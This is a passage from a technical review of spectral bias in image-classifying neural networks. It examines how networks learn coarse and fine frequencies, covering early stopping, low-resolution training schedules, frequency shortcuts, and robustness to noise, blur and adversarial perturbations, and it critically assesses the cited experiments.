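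Şirin and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of shortcuts. They think the lowest frequencies of these images mostly reflect shading and camera effects, which networks learn quickly but which predict the class less well than texture does. Another possible explanation is that the experimenters rescaled the images to a standard contrast after removing the low frequencies, which strengthened the remaining detail. According to the linear theory, this alone would speed up the learning of texture. Both explanations imply that strong coarse components had held back the learning of more useful fine ones.

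The problem was worse at low resolution. In the original networks, removing the lowest component from the test images of ground reduced accuracy by 28 percentage points at 224 pixels, 41 at 112 pixels and 47 at 56 pixels. The networks were tested on images unlike those in their training set, so these figures probably overstate how much class information the component contains. The comparison between resolutions is more informative than the individual values.

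### Early stopping

Practitioners often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, because accuracy on new images has started to fall. The order of learning can explain why this works. Suppose the labels contain random errors of variance s², and there are many more training images than components. Learning a component completely removes λb² from the squared test error, where b is its best weight. But the network also fits some of the noise in the labels, which adds about s²/m for every component, strong or weak. A component is worth learning only if

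λb² > s²/m.

With λ = 1/f² and b = 1, this means f < √m/s. Gradient descent has learned most of the waves with f up to √t by time t, so the best time to stop is roughly t = m/s². With 2,500 images and s = 5, training should stop near t = 100, when the network has learned waves up to about f = 10. If the fine waves had much larger best weights, stopping then would leave useful detail unlearned. Early stopping therefore relies on the same alignment as the kernel argument.

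Hacohen and Weinshall tested this on CIFAR-10 by amplifying either the strongest or the weakest 1.5 per cent of the images' principal components tenfold. They assumed that the weakest components are mostly noise. As they expected, early stopping helped more when they amplified the weakest components, in both linear and non-linear convolutional networks.

The experiment does not fully establish the reason. The networks were trained on amplified images but tested on unamplified ones, in which those components were ten times fainter. This mismatch alone would make a network that relied on those components do badly, even if they contained real information about the class. The assumption about noise is also doubtful for some datasets, since Balestriero and LeCun found that the weak components of TinyImageNet were quite useful for recognition.

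### Why random labels take longer to fit

Networks can fit randomly shuffled labels, so an inability to memorise cannot explain why they generalise. They take longer to fit shuffled labels than true ones, possibly because shuffled labels are not aligned with the strong components of the data. The power of shuffled labels is spread evenly over all components, most of which are weak and therefore learned slowly.

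If the four-octave example has 680 training images, one for each wave, and the real labels have a quarter of their power in each octave, gradient descent halves their squared training error by t = 2.3. Random labels have power in proportion to the number of waves in each octave, so about 1 per cent is in the coarsest octave and 75 per cent in the finest. Halving their error takes until t = 15, more than six times as long. If all the variances were equal, both sets of labels would take the same time, as they did in Hacohen and Weinshall's linear networks after whitening.

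How fast a network fits its training labels is a rough sign of how well it will generalise, at least when the data and the network stay the same. Experiments by Wadia and colleagues showed that this sign is unreliable for comparing whitened images with ordinary ones.

### Training that starts with small or blurred images

If networks use only coarse structure at first, the early part of training does not need sharp images. *EfficientTrain++* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing vision transformers trained on ordinary and low-pass ImageNet images. The accuracy curves were almost identical at first, and the network trained on low-pass images fell behind only midway through training. It kept up for longer when the filter had a higher cutoff. *EfficientTrain* (2022), the earlier version of the method, also tested a network trained on ordinary images with filtered ones. Its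 accuracy improved much faster on low-pass images than on high-pass ones, although the final accuracy was the same on both.

Wang, Yue and colleagues turned this into a training schedule. They take the Fourier transform of each image, keep only a central block of low frequencies, and transform the block back into a smaller picture. The smaller picture contains those frequencies exactly and takes less computation to process. The block grows during training until the network is trained on whole images. The schedule reduced training time by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0 for many kinds of network on ImageNet, without loss of accuracy. It also strengthens data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) over time, so the results cannot be attributed to the order of frequencies alone.

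In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to DINOv2, a method that learns image features without labels. They used images half as wide as usual for the first three-quarters of training and full-sized images for the rest. They measured the quality of the features by training a linear classifier on them.

| ImageNet training | Length | Time | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
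| Full-sized images throughout | 250 epochs | 16.6 days | 494 GFLOPs | 77.8% |
| Small images first | 200 epochs | 10.3 days | 220 GFLOPs | 76.2% |

Training was 1.6 times as fast, but accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower. About half of the speedup came from running fewer epochs. The schedule may itself reduce the number of epochs needed, because on a 100-class subset it reached 78.4 per cent accuracy after 200 epochs, while ordinary training had reached 73.5 per cent by then and needed 250 epochs to get to 78.6 per cent.

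Using 64-pixel images instead of 112-pixel ones in the first stage lowered final accuracy on the subset to 70.6 per cent, even though the last 50 epochs used full-sized images. The smaller images may have lacked enough detail. The network may also have had too few patches to learn from, because it cuts its input into patches 16 pixels wide. A 64-pixel image gives only 16 patches, compared with 49 from a 112-pixel image and 196 from a full-sized one.

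These schedules are good evidence that networks can do without fine detail for much of training. They are weaker evidence that learning coarse structure first improves generalisation, because their main benefit is that each step takes less computation. Final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, or slightly lower. Such a schedule also does not necessarily produce a network that relies mainly on coarse structure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that their schedule made the network rely more on high frequencies than it would after ordinary training, based on which kinds of corrupted images it handled better.

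### Is a smoother function a better one?

The popular argument also suggests that, among networks that fit the training data, those with smoother functions should generalise better. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that this is only partly true. They took pairs of test images and gradually blended one into the other in 50 to 100 steps, recording the network's output at each step. They then took the Fourier transform of the outputs along the path to calculate what share of the total amplitude lay at high function frequencies.

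On CIFAR-10, the functions of more accurate networks had lower frequencies on paths between images of the same class and higher frequencies on paths between images of different classes. This held whether the higher accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more training images, better data augmentation or self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. Overall, the more accurate networks' functions had higher frequencies.

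A good classifier's output is steady within a class and changes abruptly at the boundary, so smoother classifiers are not always better. Parity would require abrupt changes everywhere, whereas classes of photographs seem to require them only in some places.

The higher frequencies between classes may not improve accuracy. Suppose the output along a path is tanh(z/w), so the network switches class at z = 0. Reducing w makes the change steeper and adds high frequencies, but it doesn't change the label of any image. Longer training usually has this effect because it makes networks more confident. The halfway points on these paths are also blends of two photographs, which a classifier never has to label in practice.

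The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. The gap between the two kinds of path still widened during training, but frequencies within classes sometimes rose too. For most networks, these within-class frequencies were higher in classes with more varied images, which would make sense if such classes need a more complicated function.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also connected function frequency with spatial frequency. They added a ripple to the training labels that depended on the strength of a single wave in the image. Networks fitted the ripple most easily when the wave had a low, but non-zero, spatial frequency. The researchers suggested three possible causes: photographs vary more along coarse waves, training images provide more examples along those waves, or convolutional networks are biased towards them regardless of the data. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

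Smoothness also depends on what counts as the input. Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, treated the outputs of a hidden layer as the inputs to the rest of the network, and measured how quickly the labels changed as those inputs changed. Before training, the labels changed more quickly as a function of the outputs of deeper layers. Training reversed this, and by the end the labels were smoothest as a function of the outputs of the deepest layers. They found this in a fully connected network on MNIST and by comparing ResNet-18 variants of different depths on CIFAR-10.

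A deep network can therefore create part of the alignment that a fixed kernel needs from the start. A label that is a rough function of the pixels can become a smooth function of the features, which the later layers can then learn quickly. An alignment score calculated from the pixels may underestimate how well such a network will generalise. A score calculated from the trained features would partly measure what the network has already learned.

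## What the late-learned fine detail contributes

A network that has learned coarse structure can already label many photographs correctly. Fine detail may play any of three further roles, and all three can be true at once. It may contain more information about the class. It may be noise, which helps the network memorise its training images but is useless for new ones. Or it may predict the label in clean photographs but mislead the network once noise, blur or a deliberate attack has altered it.

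### Detail that people cannot see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a frequency radius of r = 12. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost like the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. They show eight images that the network labelled correctly when given the original or the high-frequency part, but incorrectly when given the low-frequency part.

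The researchers picked these eight images to illustrate the effect, so the examples show that it happens but not how often. To check whether the network was just responding to noise, they also split images with a standard denoising method, which separates the strongest patterns in each image from the weakest. Far fewer images then behaved like the eight examples, which suggests that the network used something more specific than noise.

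Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, provide stronger evidence that fine detail is informative. They trained and tested each network on ImageNet images passed through the same severe filter. Accuracy was about 50 per cent on high-pass images that look blank unless their contrast is boosted, and above 30 per cent on low-pass images reduced to blobs of colour. The networks could not have achieved the high-pass result by memorising noise, because the test images were new.

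A table from Wang, Wu and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images but tested them on ordinary ones, where guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Cutoff r | Trained on low-pass images | Trained on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 20% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% |
| 12 | 75% | 10% |
| 16 | 77% | 13% |

They conclude that coarse structure generalises much better, but the two kinds of network faced very different tests. In the 32-pixel example, the waves above r = 12 hold about 12 per cent of the variance. Ordinary images therefore add only a little faint detail to what the low-pass network was trained on, while nearly everything in them is new to the high-pass network. The table measures how well each network tolerates unfamiliar input as much as it measures the information in each band.

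### Memorising shuffled labels

The same networks could memorise training labels from fine detail alone. The high-pass filter at r = 16 leaves only the diagonal waves in the corners of the frequency plane, yet the network still fitted 94 per cent of its training labels.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also compared a ResNet-18 trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels for 100 epochs with one trained on shuffled labels, which needed 300 epochs to reach a similar training accuracy. They measured accuracy on low-pass versions of the training images throughout training. With true labels, the network classified about 40 per cent of the low-pass images at r = 4 correctly after one epoch. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing that helped it classify those images. They infer that networks learn coarse structure first when the labels are real, but treat all frequencies alike when the labels are random.

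They attribute this to people having labelled the images by what they could see, which makes coarse structure the quickest way to reduce the loss. That explanation is a version of the class-difference account, but the result does not rule out overall variance as a cause. Shuffling the labels leaves the variances unchanged, so coarse waves would still settle first in a linear network. They would contribute almost nothing, though, because random labels have so little of their power in those waves.

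The comparison also used only low-pass images. A network that has memorised labels must separate images that lie close together, so almost any alteration could make it misclassify them. Testing the network on high-pass versions of the training images would have shown whether it depended on fine detail in particular.

### Where "high" begins

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) chose their cutoffs by eye, filtering images as far as they could while keeping the objects easy to recognise. They settled on r = 11 for CIFAR-10 and r = 4.25 for the house numbers in SVHN. They then trained 200-layer residual networks and measured their error rates on test images. The mixed training set also included images with a random tenth of their Fourier coefficients removed.

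| Dataset | Training images | Error, ordinary test images | Error, low-pass test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| SVHN | ordinary | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| SVHN | low-pass | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | mixed | 1.9% | 4.9% |

A network can classify CIFAR-10 images almost as well without the detail above f = 11. A network trained and tested on low-pass images, which lack this detail, misclassified 7.1 per cent of them, compared with 5.2 per cent for a network trained and tested on whole images. But a network trained with the detail came to depend on it, and its error rate more than quadrupled when the detail was removed.

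Later papers often cite this experiment as evidence that networks prefer high frequencies. Jo and Bengio made the broader claim that networks rely on whatever image statistics their training set has. The largest gap they found between error rates supports this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with some waves, both coarse and fine, removed at random misclassified 5.9 per cent of similar images and 34.2 per cent of low-pass ones.

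To define frequency bands less arbitrarily, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into rings of equal "energy". They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for two datasets of 160-pixel images (animals from ImageNet, and faces). They then removed one ring at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell most when they removed the third or fourth ring on CIFAR-10, and the second or third on SVHN. On the larger images, removing the lower rings generally had the largest effect. Architecture changed the size of the effect slightly, and depth hardly changed it. Abello and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and suggested that "mid-frequency" would describe the effect better.

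They define energy as the magnitude of a Fourier coefficient, not its square, so each ring contains the same total amplitude rather than the same power. If amplitude falls as 1/f while the number of waves grows as f, the rings have roughly equal widths, and the innermost of five holds more than half of the variance. Removing the middle or outer rings therefore adds very little squared error, which helps to explain their finding that doing so always reduced accuracy the most per unit of squared error.

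The last column below uses the 32-pixel example with α = 2.

| Source | Images | What counts as high | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Bengio | CIFAR-10 | f above 11 | 15% |
| Jo and Bengio | SVHN | f above 4.25 | 42% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | f above 4, 8, 12 or 16 | 46%, 25%, 12% or 3% |
| Abello and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN | outer rings of five | under 50% for the outer four |

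Almost any classifier of small photographs depends on high frequencies if the cutoff is 4, but a classifier can do without them and lose little accuracy if the cutoff is 12. The cutoffs are also easy to mix up. Şirin and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 results with Jo and Bengio's as though the cutoff had been 4.25, which is the value for SVHN.

### Noise, blur and fog

If networks use faint detail, disturbing it should cause errors. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard set of artificial corruptions. It takes much less random noise to obscure fine waves than coarse ones, and blur removes fine waves directly. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the coarse waves.

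They compared ordinary training with training on images with added Gaussian noise, adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, and training with either a fixed low-pass or a fixed high-pass filter in front of the network. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity for the corrupted images.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise added | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
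|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 54% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 65% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 78% |

Training with noise made the network much better on noisy images and much worse on foggy ones. The low-pass filter had a similar effect, which supports the view that noise training works by making the network ignore fine detail, as the linear denoiser discussed earlier does.

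This supports the fragility account, but it also shows that networks relying on coarse structure are fragile in a different way. The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations, raised accuracy to 78 per cent on shot noise, 88 per cent on blur and 95 per cent in fog, with 97 per cent on clean images.

A corruption's frequency spectrum does not fully predict whether training on similar noise will help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting it to do better in fog. Instead, accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent in the lightest fog and from 74 to 46 per cent in the heaviest. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because images have so much of their power at low frequencies. Phase may also matter, since noise with fog's spectrum lacks fog's spatial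 structure. Fog also reduces the contrast of the underlying image.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. The usual method follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Many researchers assumed that these perturbations consist of fine detail, and some proposed JPEG compression or blurring as a defence.

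Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over the spectrum. Most waves on the grid are fine, so most of the perturbations' power was at high frequencies. After adversarial training, the perturbations were mostly coarse. The ordinary network was also sensitive to random changes at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who expects blurring can use coarser waves. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that the best defended ImageNet networks of the time were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones.

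Smoothing the network itself does not help much against adversarial attacks either. Wang, Wu and colleagues blended neighbouring weights in the first-layer kernels of a trained network, which weakens its response to fine detail. The strongest smoothing reduced accuracy on clean images from 86 to 63 per cent and raised accuracy under a standard attack from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent, still below chance. Adversarial training reached 71 per cent on clean images and 40 per cent under attack.

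Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequency of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset. They divided the spectrum into 64 bands and counted the upper half as high frequency. The perturbations that most affected ordinary networks were at high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. They also trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of the bands. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2 per cent for CIFAR-10, 10 per cent for TinyImageNet and 35 per cent for ImageNet.

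The labels "low" and "high" also obscure part of the difference here, because the bands are defined relative to the pixel grid. The same band has seven times as many cycles per image at 224 pixels as at 32, so a "low to middle" frequency on ImageNet can be finer, relative to the object, than anything in a CIFAR-10 image. Maiya and colleagues report the same pattern at other image sizes, so resolution is probably not the whole explanation.

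Ortega Caro and colleagues instead attribute high-frequency perturbations to small convolution kernels, whatever the training images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that both the dataset and the network's frequency bias matter. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, add the training method as a factor. Not all the evidence points to differences between datasets. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), which used wavelets, another way to divide an image into scales, found a consistent pattern across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with perturbations mostly in the finer part of the coarse bands.

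In linear regression, the most effective small perturbation follows the pixel gradient and so has the same spectrum as the weights, which depend on both the data and the training. In the earlier example of two waves, the best weights were 1 at f = 1 and 3 at f = 8. An attack on the fully trained model would put nine times as much power into the fine wave as into the coarse one. Early in training, when the weights were 0.63 and 0.05, an attack would use almost only the coarse wave. A faint wave needs a large weight to be useful, but that weight also makes the output sensitive to small changes in the wave, so the late-learned detail can be both useful and fragile.

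One part of the dispute seems to rest on a misreading. Yin and colleagues found that training a network on fog-like noise protected it against low-frequency perturbations but did not improve its accuracy in fog. Maiya and colleagues found that training on low-frequency perturbations gives the same protection, and present this as contradicting Yin and colleagues.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through self-attention, which computes weighted averages. Averaging smooths out fine detail, and *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention weakens high frequencies further with each layer. Transformers might therefore be vulnerable at lower frequencies than convolutional networks.

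In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) made adversarial images for each network from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then tested the network on low-pass versions with a rising cutoff. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same on the coarsest versions of the adversarial and ordinary images. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the adversarial images peaked at around 40 per cent and then fell to zero. For three transformers, accuracy on the two kinds of image differed by 10 to 20 percentage points even at low frequencies.

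Chen and colleagues recommend filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks from attacks. This defence peaks at 40 per cent, which is a poor result, especially since the attacks were not designed to get around the filter. The comparison between architectures is more useful, although the images are all small and larger photographs might produce different results.

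### Frequency shortcuts in photographs

Fine detail can also mislead a network in unaltered images. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, who used artificial images to show that a network can learn a class made only of fine detail before the other classes, looked for frequency shortcuts in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A frequency shortcut is a narrow set of spatial frequencies that a classifier relies on because it separates the training classes easily.

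For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the test images and ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose. They then filtered every test image, including those of other classes, to keep only the 5 per cent of frequencies ranked highest for that class. If the network had learned a shortcut for the class, it should still recognise the class in these filtered images and also give the same label to images of other classes.

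| Network and class | Recognised, whole images | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other images given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| VGG-16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 trained on restyled images, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

The restyled training images had artificial textures, which were meant to make the network use shapes, but it learned a shape-based shortcut for cats instead. A vision transformer tested on the same remnants recognised 82 per cent of the cats and 92 per cent of the container ships, so the shortcuts are not limited to convolutional networks. High rates in the last column are ambiguous, because images reduced to 5 per cent of their frequencies look like nothing in the training set, and a network may have a default label for unfamiliar inputs.

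Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings, toys and sculptures of related objects. They substituted horses for zebras, and the ordinary ResNet-18 labelled only 3 per cent of the horses "zebra". They take this as a failure to learn the animal's shape. The result does show that the network relies on stripes, but stripes are what distinguish a zebra from a horse, and a network that called every horse a zebra would hardly be better. Their example of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, whom the network confidently labelled a zebra, is more convincing evidence of a harmful shortcut.

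### When coarse structure is the shortcut

In the texture tasks described earlier, which Şirin and colleagues studied in June 2026, the misleading cue is coarse and the reliable one is fine. For types of ground, they trained a ResNet-50 with six settings of stochastic gradient descent. Removing only the lowest component, which in their transform is the average brightness of each colour channel, raised average accuracy from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent. Removing the next three as well raised it to 76.8 per cent. Most of the shortcut was therefore the picture's overall colour and brightness, which have no spatial pattern.

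These tasks also reversed the usual pattern, in which fine detail is more fragile than coarse cues. Light fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70 per cent, while blur made little difference, because the networks relied on coarse cues. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40 per cent.

Large pretrained models responded differently to the removal of low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues kept each model's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on them. On the ground images, removing low frequencies improved the accuracy of DINOv2 by up to 1.5 per cent and at first barely changed that of its larger successor, DINOv3. It sharply lowered the accuracy of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions. They conclude that CLIP depends heavily on coarse information. But CLIP learned its features from unfiltered images,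 so its accuracy may have fallen simply because the filtered ones were unfamiliar.

Small transformers trained from scratch mostly benefited from the filter, as convolutional networks did, but neither transformer benefited on fabric photographs. These photographs show people wearing the garments, so the background and body shape add strong coarse patterns. Şirin and colleagues attribute the exceptions to transformers' stronger preference for low frequencies.

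How much the fine detail matters therefore depends on what the label refers to. The finest waves add a percentage point or two of accuracy in telling cats from ships in small photographs. They matter more for finding small objects in a large scene. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested an object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and its score fell from 35.6 to 27.5 when they removed frequencies above r = 128. They did not retrain the detector, so part of the fall may come from unfamiliar input. In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, some objects scored higher after filtering.

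In other tasks the label depends on texture, such as the weave of a fabric, the cells in a tissue sample, or the difference between gravel and grass. Networks that identify which collection a photograph came from also did better with fine detail than with coarse structure. Fine detail can also help networks recognise generated images, because a real and a generated picture can show the same object in the same layout. Şirin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise images from one generator, Midjourney, and tested it on images from another, Glide. Removing low frequencies raised its accuracy by up to 25 per cent.
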